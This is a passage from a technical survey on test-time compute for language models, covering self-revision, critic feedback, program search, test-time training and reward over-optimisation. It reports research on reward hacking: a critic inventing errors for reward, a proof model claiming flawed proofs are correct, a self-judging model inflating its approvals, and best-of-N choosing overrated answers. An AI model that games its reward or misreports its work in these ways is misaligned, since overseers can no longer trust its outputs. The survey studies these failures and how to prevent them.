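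Revision can also spoil correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers without new information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The change in accuracy is

change = (1 − A) × fix rate − A × break rate

A is the accuracy before revision, the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the break rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, A was 0.174, the fix rate was 0.350 and the break rate was 0.191, so accuracy rose by 25.5 points. If the model had started at 90% accuracy, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by 13.7 points.

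The starting accuracy in that example is suspiciously low. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports 81.6% accuracy for the same model on GSM8K without revision, so part of the gain may come from repairing unfinished or badly formatted answers.

### Which feedback helps most

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, the model received either a critique or only a statement that it was wrong. Llama-4-Maverick solved about 47% of the AIME 2024 problems with only the statement and 73.3% with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini. The critic had the correct answer, which a filter removed from the critiques. A critic without an answer key would probably help less.

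Models also failed to use good feedback. When the strongest model never corrected an error, it had usually received clear and accurate critiques. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options, although they could have found the right one by simple elimination.

Tests can supply details about faulty code without a critic. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, gave two models from 2024 one attempt to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs.

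| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert comments | 50.2% | 56.0% |
| Warnings from a code-analysis tool | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| General request to fix the code | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Test output | 60.4% | 66.6% |

The "expert" comments were written by GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, so their poor result shows that a bad critique can be worse than none, not that experts are unhelpful. For GPT-4o, the advantage of test output came from the harder tasks, which were based on real projects. GPT-4o repaired 42.1% of these with test output and 35.7% with the general request. On the short functions in HumanEval, the general request did slightly better. A model will probably notice the median function's problem with even lengths by rereading the code, but in a large program it may not guess which inputs fail. In a smaller Java experiment, test output and a bare "wrong" didn't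 differ significantly.

There is less evidence on marking the first error. Zhang cites 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues that distinguishes finding a mistake from correcting a known one, and describes finding it as a separate bottleneck. A process reward model's step scores could therefore be useful feedback, provided the step they mark is wrong.

Weaker models have more to gain from feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 86.3% of deliberately damaged responses on its own and 95.6% with feedback. Feedback raised a small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

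But some models often fail even with perfect feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every broken rule, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

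In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt made two models that repeated themselves much more likely to write a new draft, but raised their final success rates by only 5 and 11 points.

### When another revision does harm

A loop with an exact checker stops at the first pass, so it never revises a correct answer. With an imperfect judge, it may reject a correct answer, have the model rewrite it and then accept a wrong one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, work out when another revision is worthwhile. If b is the probability that the current answer is correct, replacing A with b in the formula above gives the expected gain from one more revision. The gain is positive only if

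b < fix rate / (fix rate + break rate)

With the fix and break rates of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is 0.65, so a system should keep an answer that it estimates is 70% likely to be correct. In three settings that Wu and colleagues measured, the limit ranged from 0.29 to 0.95, so no fixed number of revisions suits all of them.

VRR-Stop collects eight verdicts from a judge on each answer and uses them to calculate b, the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of the first answers are correct. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the answer is correct, and each rejection divides them by three. Six acceptances and two rejections multiply the odds by 2^6 × (1/3)^2, or 7.1, so b is 0.88 and the loop stops. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent.

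In one test on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues deliberately used an unsuitable revision prompt. Without revision, 70.0% of the answers were correct. Five forced revisions lowered this to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop reached 72.2%. VRR-Stop's 60.6-point lead over forced revision is mainly due to the harmful prompt, and its 2.2-point lead over no revision may be due to chance. With a suitable prompt, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop reached only 84.5%.

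A simpler safeguard is to keep the best answer so far. In Wu and colleagues' version, a new answer replaces the old one only if it gets at least five more of the eight votes. With a judge that barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, this rule kept accuracy at 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without revision. Accuracy with VRR-Stop fell to 22.3%.

Tests that give the same result on every run need no such margin. In the median example, the system keeps the first program, which passes six tests, and discards the second, which passes four.

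### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the critic

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language have no tests and often no final answer to compare, so a revision loop for them needs a good critic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The critic lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
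- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but details are missing or slightly wrong
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or gap

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and during training the critic earned

1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

A score of 1 for a proof that the expert rated 0.5 therefore earned half the reward.

Under this reward, a critic that gives a flawed proof a 0 earns full marks even if it invents the errors it lists, and invented errors don't help the model revise. The team trained a second model to judge whether the listed problems are real and justify the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that judgment. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model also supplied these quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

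The critic then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. This model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found errors. Shao and colleagues had it write an assessment after each proof and used the reward

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment scores well if it agrees with the critic and lists real problems. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 with an accurate assessment and 0 with a claim that it is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

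At inference, the finished model writes and criticises proofs. In the simpler of two procedures, it rereads its proof and assessment and revises until it gives the proof a 1 or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average score rose substantially as the model was allowed more attempts. The critic used to train the model also gave these scores.

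For the hardest problems, the model writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. The system selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and matches each with eight critiques, preferably ones that found a problem. The model then writes one revised proof for each proof-critique pair, for a total of 512 per round. The process stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Averaging the three-level scores gives a fine ranking for selecting proofs, and the written critiques guide the revisions.

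If a flawed proof had a 90% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 64 only 0.1% of the time. An error that the critic always overlooks would still get through, but here mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real errors in its proof.

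### Revising a group of solutions with step scores

PRISM, an algorithm from March 2026, also revises a group of solutions, but needs no special training. A prompted language model labels the steps of each solution, and a fixed rule turns the labels into a score between 0 and 1. If a few solutions hold most of the total weight, the system draws a new group from the current one in proportion to the weights, much as sequential Monte Carlo does. No solution may take up more than 30% of the new group.

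The model then revises each solution with the step feedback in its prompt. If the revision scores s′, the system accepts it with probability

min(1, (s′/s)^1.25)

The system always accepts a revision with a higher score. If a revision halves the score, the system accepts it with probability 0.42, so the model can sometimes abandon an approach that looks promising but doesn't lead to a solution. After the last round, the system chooses the answer by a vote weighted by the scores.

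PRISM's developers used the open model gpt-oss-20b in every role, with ten solutions and five rounds of revision.

| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the original ten | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Score-weighted vote of the original ten | 77.8% | 64.7% |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 71.4% |

The scores helped little in choosing among the original solutions, so most of the gain came from the revisions. Several methods that revise without step scores did worse on GPQA than the majority vote, so rewriting alone wasn't enough. However, PRISM used almost eight times as much compute as that vote, and the comparison doesn't show what a vote among eight times as many solutions would have achieved. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, a method that repeatedly merges solutions used less compute and reached 77.8%, ahead of PRISM's 75.4%.

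### Searching for better programs with a measured score

Once the median function passes all ten tests, a pass/fail reward can't guide further improvement, but a measured running time can, for example by favouring a version that finds the middle number without sorting the whole list. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use measured scores like this to search for programs.

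*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. People supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that scores each candidate. A language model proposes a change, the system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it. Only correct programs with high scores enter a database, which the system uses to build later prompts. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model's weights don't change, so all the progress is in the stored programs.

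A graded score lets the search keep a program that is better but not yet good enough. In *RadonBench* (2026), programs construct sets of points for a geometry problem, and each "Radon point" in a set counts as a violation. A convex set with k violations scores

0.50 + 0.49/(1 + k)

and one with none scores 1. Nine violations give 0.549, four give 0.598 and one gives 0.745. With pass or fail, all three would score zero, and the system would have no reason to prefer the set with one violation.

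As with the three-letter texts, when the search keeps each success, the numbers of attempts needed for each improvement are added together rather than multiplied. If a solution needs ten improvements and each has a 10% chance per attempt, the search takes about 100 attempts. It would take about ten billion if all ten had to appear at once.

In a real search, revising the program with the fewest violations may lead to no further improvement, so AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in features such as length and complexity.

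The evaluator determines what counts as progress, so the model must not be able to change it. In *RadonBench*, the model can edit only four functions that construct the points, while the geometry code, the resource limits and the evaluator stay fixed.

Such searches can now be cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that a search costing $28 set ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known circle packings. A single Python script prompts a language model for one change at a time and tracks the best program so far, and an independent verifier checks the packings.

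In their standard form, AlphaEvolve and similar systems get each new program from a single request, during which the model can't run code. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments between official evaluations, so it can investigate why a program scored badly before submitting the next one.

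## Using the reward to update the model on the problem at hand

A program search can run for thousands of attempts, but the model that writes the programs never improves. It can use only the lessons that fit in its prompt. Test-time training changes the model as well:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the test problem.
2. A reward function scores them.
3. An update to the weights makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
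4. The updated model writes the next group.

The system repeats these steps until it finds a good enough answer or runs out of budget. Later attempts benefit from earlier ones without rereading them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same kind of update, but it has to produce a model that does well on average on new problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that a model training on one test problem only has to solve that problem once, so its average attempt can be poor, and the system can discard the new weights afterwards.

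### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, compares each attempt with the others in its group. The size and direction of the update depend on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass a binary check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that pass each have an advantage of +1.73, and the six that fail each have −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

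With a success rate of p and G attempts in a group, the probability of equal rewards is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Equal rewards, group of 8 | Equal rewards, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 6% | Almost never |

An exact pass-or-fail reward can't help the model solve a single test problem unless the system also gives partial credit or trains on related problems. Until the first success, all the rewards in each group are equal, so the weights don't change, and once an attempt succeeds, the system has its answer and can stop.

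### Why the size of a score matters

Squaring every score doesn't change which attempt best-of-N picks, but it can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four attempts score 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is 0.475, so training makes the second attempt slightly more probable. After squaring, the second attempt scores 0.25 and the mean is 0.28, so training makes it less probable.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned reward models that were almost equally good at selecting finished repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Selecting with model A raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 percentage points, and selecting with model B raised it by 4.5. Each model was also used to provide rewards in ordinary training, where a coding agent learned from many software tasks. The agent improved steadily with rewards from A, but with rewards from B its training became unstable and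 eventually collapsed.

A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the observed success rates, was a third of B's. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. Best-of-N can still select a correct attempt despite many such errors, as long as a correct attempt gets the highest score, but training uses the score of every attempt.

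B was worse on both measures, so the comparison doesn't show whether AUC or calibration mattered more. Some calibration errors should do no harm in group-relative training. For example, adding 0.2 to every score also raises the mean by 0.2, so the advantages don't change. Errors do harm when they differ between attempts at the same problem.

For their final system, Shum and colleagues trained a better reward model and added its score s, between 0 and 1, to the result of the tests:

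- 1 + s if the repair passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the repair fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A passing repair therefore never scores below a failing one, and eight failed repairs in a group still receive eight different rewards. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for training on tests alone. When trained on the learned score alone, the agent improved faster at first but had a weaker final result. A poorly calibrated reward model also lowered scores on other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, where the agent trained with it reached 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for the agent trained on tests.

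### What partial credit teaches

Kwok and colleagues also used a continuous score to learn from groups of attempts that all failed, again in ordinary training. They added their judge's score for the reasoning to the usual reward for a correct answer and trained Qwen3-8B on MATH problems with GRPO. The model reached the same accuracy with about 10% fewer updates. The gain was larger on one simulated robot task, where the judge scored the robot's progress from video frames. Training needed 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rate, and the final rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69. These results are averages over three runs on MATH and five on the robot task.

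Partial credit can also come from a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and contain exactly three bullet points. A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3, while a strict check would give it zero.

Judging items separately can also reduce noise. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items, versus up to 0.25 for a single verdict. In their tests, the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 55% of fully correct responses when it judged them as a whole, but accepted 86% of satisfied requirements when it judged them one at a time. It rejected about 71% of failures either way.

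They also used ordinary training to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with this judge and checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with exact programmed checks gave a score of 88.9%.

Partial credit can make an incomplete answer the best choice. Suppose one approach always meets three of four requirements, while another meets all four half the time and only one otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.625, so training favours the approach that never fully succeeds. Reducing the reward for incomplete answers can prevent this. If incomplete answers earn only half their checklist score, the averages become 0.375 and 0.56, and training favours the second approach.

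A learned judge can also start approving too many responses, especially if it shares its weights with the model in training. Dash and colleagues had one model both write and judge the responses. Updates could then raise the reward by making the judge approve responses more often, and the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 updates. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalizing it for approving failed responses stopped the collapse, but the best score was 77.0%. A system that judges its own attempts while training on a test problem could fail in the same way.

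Another form of partial credit rewards only the correct beginning of a failed trace. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts from ordinary training. In 88% of them, at least one step was correct before the first error, and on average the correct beginning made up 34% of the trace. To avoid treating biased step scores as exact quantities, their method uses a process reward model only to locate the first error. Tokens before the error get a small reward, and tokens after it get none.

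They also tested whether such beginnings are worth keeping. For 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct beginning. Continuing had an advantage in this comparison, because the model wrote 32 continuations from each beginning and so had up to 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 32.

Evidence from test-time training suggests that partial credit works best when it adapts to the current attempts. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares four rewards on three tasks, including image classification and the strategy game Blotto. In the table, 0 is the task's baseline and 1 is the best human result.

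| Reward | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 for beating the baseline | 0.210 |
| 1 for beating the best result so far | 0.290 |
| Four levels, with the highest for a score of at least 0.80 | 0.294 |
| Four levels, with the highest for a score near the top of the group | 1.033 |

The fixed threshold of 0.80 probably failed because it rarely distinguished better attempts from worse ones. The image classifier's baseline was already above it, while the Blotto scores were far below it. A threshold based on the group's scores keeps rewarding the better attempts as the model improves.

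### AlphaProof and easier versions of a problem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs. AlphaProof keeps the exact checker but changes the problems the model trains on. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes proof steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search uses both to look for a proof. Each step subtracts one point from the reward, so shorter proofs score higher. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, so it learns nothing from failed attempts at a hard problem.

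For each hard problem, AlphaProof uses a language model and a set of programmed rules to write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. It tries to prove or disprove these along with the original. Some are easy enough to solve, and training on their solutions, including disproofs of false variants, prepares the network for harder ones. A badly chosen variant may waste time, but the network can't learn a false proof from it, because Lean checks every solution.

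The table gives results on 258 past IMO problems and 189 from the Putnam competition. A TPU is Google's chip for AI.

| Method and average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, and Hubert and colleagues don't report how search alone would do with that much. The gains also varied by subject. After test-time training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. At the 2024 IMO, it proved three of the five problems outside geometry, with two to three days of test-time training for each. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics.

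### TTRL and the majority answer

Test-time training can also use questions that have no checker. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 64 attempts at each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. The questions come from a whole benchmark, without the answers, so the model can apply what it learns on one question to others. The votes also change as the model improves.

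Training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Accuracy on GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Across the benchmarks, single attempts by the trained model were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the accuracy of that vote didn't limit what training could achieve.

Part of the improvement probably came from the model finishing its answers properly. Before training, the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those at medium difficulty. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and shortened its answers from 2,339 to 624 tokens. The original model apparently failed some easy problems because its answers rambled, perhaps past the limit of 3,072 tokens. This explanation fits a DeepSeek reasoning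 model less well, because that model had a limit of 32,768 tokens and still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

On hard questions, the majority answer is often wrong, but many of the rewards based on it can still be correct. Suppose the right answer is 15. Three of ten attempts end in 12, one ends in 15 and the other six end in six different wrong answers. The vote picks 12, but six of the ten rewards are correct, because those six attempts are wrong and get zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

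That 92% makes the reward look safer than it is. In the example, the mean reward is 0.3, so the three attempts ending in 12 score above the mean and the other seven, including the correct one, score below it. The update therefore makes 12 more common and 15 less common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes in every round, and uses external tools to check answers before they count. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Requiring strong agreement helps when votes are scattered, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes nearly every time. Niu and colleagues also name such shared errors as the main weakness of rewards based on agreement.

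Majority voting also discards information, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If 30 attempts give one answer and 28 give another, the second answer gets zero reward, the same as an answer that appears once.

### Training for one exceptional solution

When the reward is a measured quantity such as running time, different valid solutions get different scores, so the model can keep learning after its first success. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al.) uses such rewards to look for a solution better than any known one.

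Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which can favour safe solutions over risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its reward R:

advantage = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) in the group − 1

Suppose four attempts have rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Subtracting the mean gives −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, so an ordinary update reinforces the best two. With β = 10, the new formula gives −0.87, −0.65, −0.05 and +1.58, so it reinforces only the best attempt. A large β can make training unstable early on, but a small β has little effect later, when the remaining improvements are tiny, so the system adjusts β during training. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from its original weights.

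Each group of 64 attempts starts from the same earlier solution. The system gives priority to starting points that have high rewards or have led to good solutions, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Each version of the method used the open model gpt-oss-120b to make 25,600 attempts at writing a fast kernel for an H100 chip.

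| Version | Fastest kernel, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Constant β | 1,484 |
| Ordinary average-reward training | 1,986 |
| No training, but starting from earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full training objective, always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Ordinary training, always starting from scratch | 5,329 |
| Best of 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Starting from earlier solutions brought the largest improvement, without changing the weights. Training from scratch was barely better than independent sampling. Training became valuable only when it built on earlier solutions and concentrated on the best attempts. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might help the weaker versions.

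In other experiments, the method set records on most problems. It lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing whole numbers into two sets, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Independent sampling with the same model also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906. The method fell short of AlphaEvolve on one mathematical inequality and didn't significantly beat the best human entries in a second kernel competition. A typical run cost about $500.

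More updates don't always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), test-time training on code worked best after one or two updates and then got worse, whereas TTT-Discover makes 50. The paper attributes this to its reward, which gave useful scores to most attempts from the start. But running time also gives a different score to every valid kernel, so the cause may be another difference, such as the paper's use of plain GRPO, its total of only 320 attempts, or its lack of the measures that keep TTT-Discover's attempts varied.

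Updating a large model also takes a lot of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system that trains only a small model, which proposes what to change in a solution. A larger model with fixed weights then writes the new version, and the system uses that version's reward to train the small model.

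## Testing a reward before relying on it

Each extra attempt makes a system more likely to find a right answer, but also more likely to find a wrong answer that the reward scores too highly. The first effect usually dominates when there are few attempts, but with many, best-of-N can end up submitting rare wrong answers that the reward scores far too highly, and success falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A small experiment on labelled problems can reveal it, along with most other faults of a reward.

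### How more attempts can lower success

The running example has a solve rate of 0.3 and a reward that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Finer scores helped earlier because nearly all the attempts with the highest scores were correct. Suppose instead that 3% of attempts get the very highest scores and two thirds of these are wrong, perhaps because one kind of faulty argument scores well.

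| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Accepted | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Rejected | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The reward accepts exactly the same attempts as before. The earlier formulas give the probability of success for two ways of using it.

| Attempts | Highest score | Random accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
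| 4 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

With eight attempts, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets a very high score. Usually none does, and the system submits an ordinary accepted attempt, which is right 84% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance is 95%, and the submitted answer is then right only a third of the time.

AUC again barely registers the difference. It is 0.89 for this reward, compared with 0.90 for the plain accept-or-reject version.

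### The first measured law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, which they used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the best of n responses, and the gold model scored that response.

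They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the submitted responses differ in distribution from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.2 for 8 responses, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the average gain in gold reward followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 responses, and the gain there is 1. At 60,000 responses it has dropped to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses and then tested its prediction for 60,000.

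Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. When a larger model wrote the responses, selection helped less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, and one that scores four points above is two points better. Selecting for higher scores would therefore raise average quality by half as much as it raises the score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a proxy that scores unusual responses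 inaccurately.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the law. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, stronger selection gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M by only 12%. The law fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. It leaves out constants that vary between tasks, so it can't tell a developer how many attempts are safe.

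### Selecting less greedily

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can fail by picking an overrated attempt even when the reward is accurate on average. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. A reward that overrates one attempt in a hundred by 0.5 and scores the rest exactly has this error, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². If we sample 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated.

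The upper bound on best-of-N's loss has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more attempts are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows as √N times the reward's typical error. On some specially constructed problems, best-of-N loses about as much as the second part allows.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, calculates a cutoff score and chooses among the responses above it, each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With the caution setting β at 0.05, the cutoff is 0.75, so the method picks the first response with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Raising β to 0.2 lowers the cutoff and changes the probabilities to 0.54, 0.42, 0.04 and 0. With a cutoff of 0.75 and β at 0.05, the method can make no response more than five times as likely as it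 is under the model itself, so rare overrated responses stay rare no matter how many attempts the system makes.

The remedy adds a second setting to tune and needs somewhat more sampling. For a typical error of 0.01, leaving out constants, the required number of attempts grows in proportion to 100, compared with about 22 for a well-tuned best-of-N. The measured benefit depended on the reward. When a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, made 8,192 attempts on grade-school problems, selecting with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% under best-of-N and raised it by 0.9% under the remedy. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the remedy by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case, which favours their method.

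Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. One of their remedies is soft best-of-n, which picks response i with probability

e^(λr_i) / Σ e^(λr_j)

When λ is zero, the reward has no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In the running example, suppose the three groups have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. With very many attempts, success is 0.43 for λ = 1, 0.73 for λ = 10 and 0.37 for λ = 50. The choice of λ therefore determines whether most of the loss is recovered or only a little.

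The HedgeTune algorithm needs a sample of responses with both the reward's score and the true quality. It can tune λ in soft selection, the number of attempts in ordinary best-of-n, or the single setting of best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of attempts at random for each question. After this calibration, soft selection needs hardly any more computation than best-of-n.

One test reversed the ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 responses, so that higher scores within that group meant lower quality. With about 50 or more attempts, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Another test used small reward models trained on noisy labels. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak, and when a reward model was always misleading, the best setting was to ignore it.

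Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem can't hold for every reward. If the top 0.1% of attempts in the running example are all correct, and the rest of the top 3% contain the same number of wrong attempts as before, success is 0.70 with eight attempts, 0.40 with 100 and 0.75 with 1,000. A single turning point is guaranteed only if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, so it is safer to measure success over the whole range of N the system might use.

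*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the reward's uncertainty from each score before choosing a solution. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as N, the number of sampled solutions, increased, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. However, the penalty also lowers the scores of correct but unfamiliar solutions.

Soft selection has had modest results in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions and deliberately wrong predictions of how the robot responds to commands. When the predictions understated the robot's response, soft selection raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0%. When they overstated it, a different setting raised the rate from 47.8% to 52.2%. No single setting was best throughout.

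### Harm on easy questions

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often a model solved them in ten attempts, then compared best-of-32 with a majority vote at each level. Best-of-32 did worse than the vote on easy problems and better on hard ones.

This is what one would expect, because agreement between attempts is good evidence only on problems that the model usually solves.

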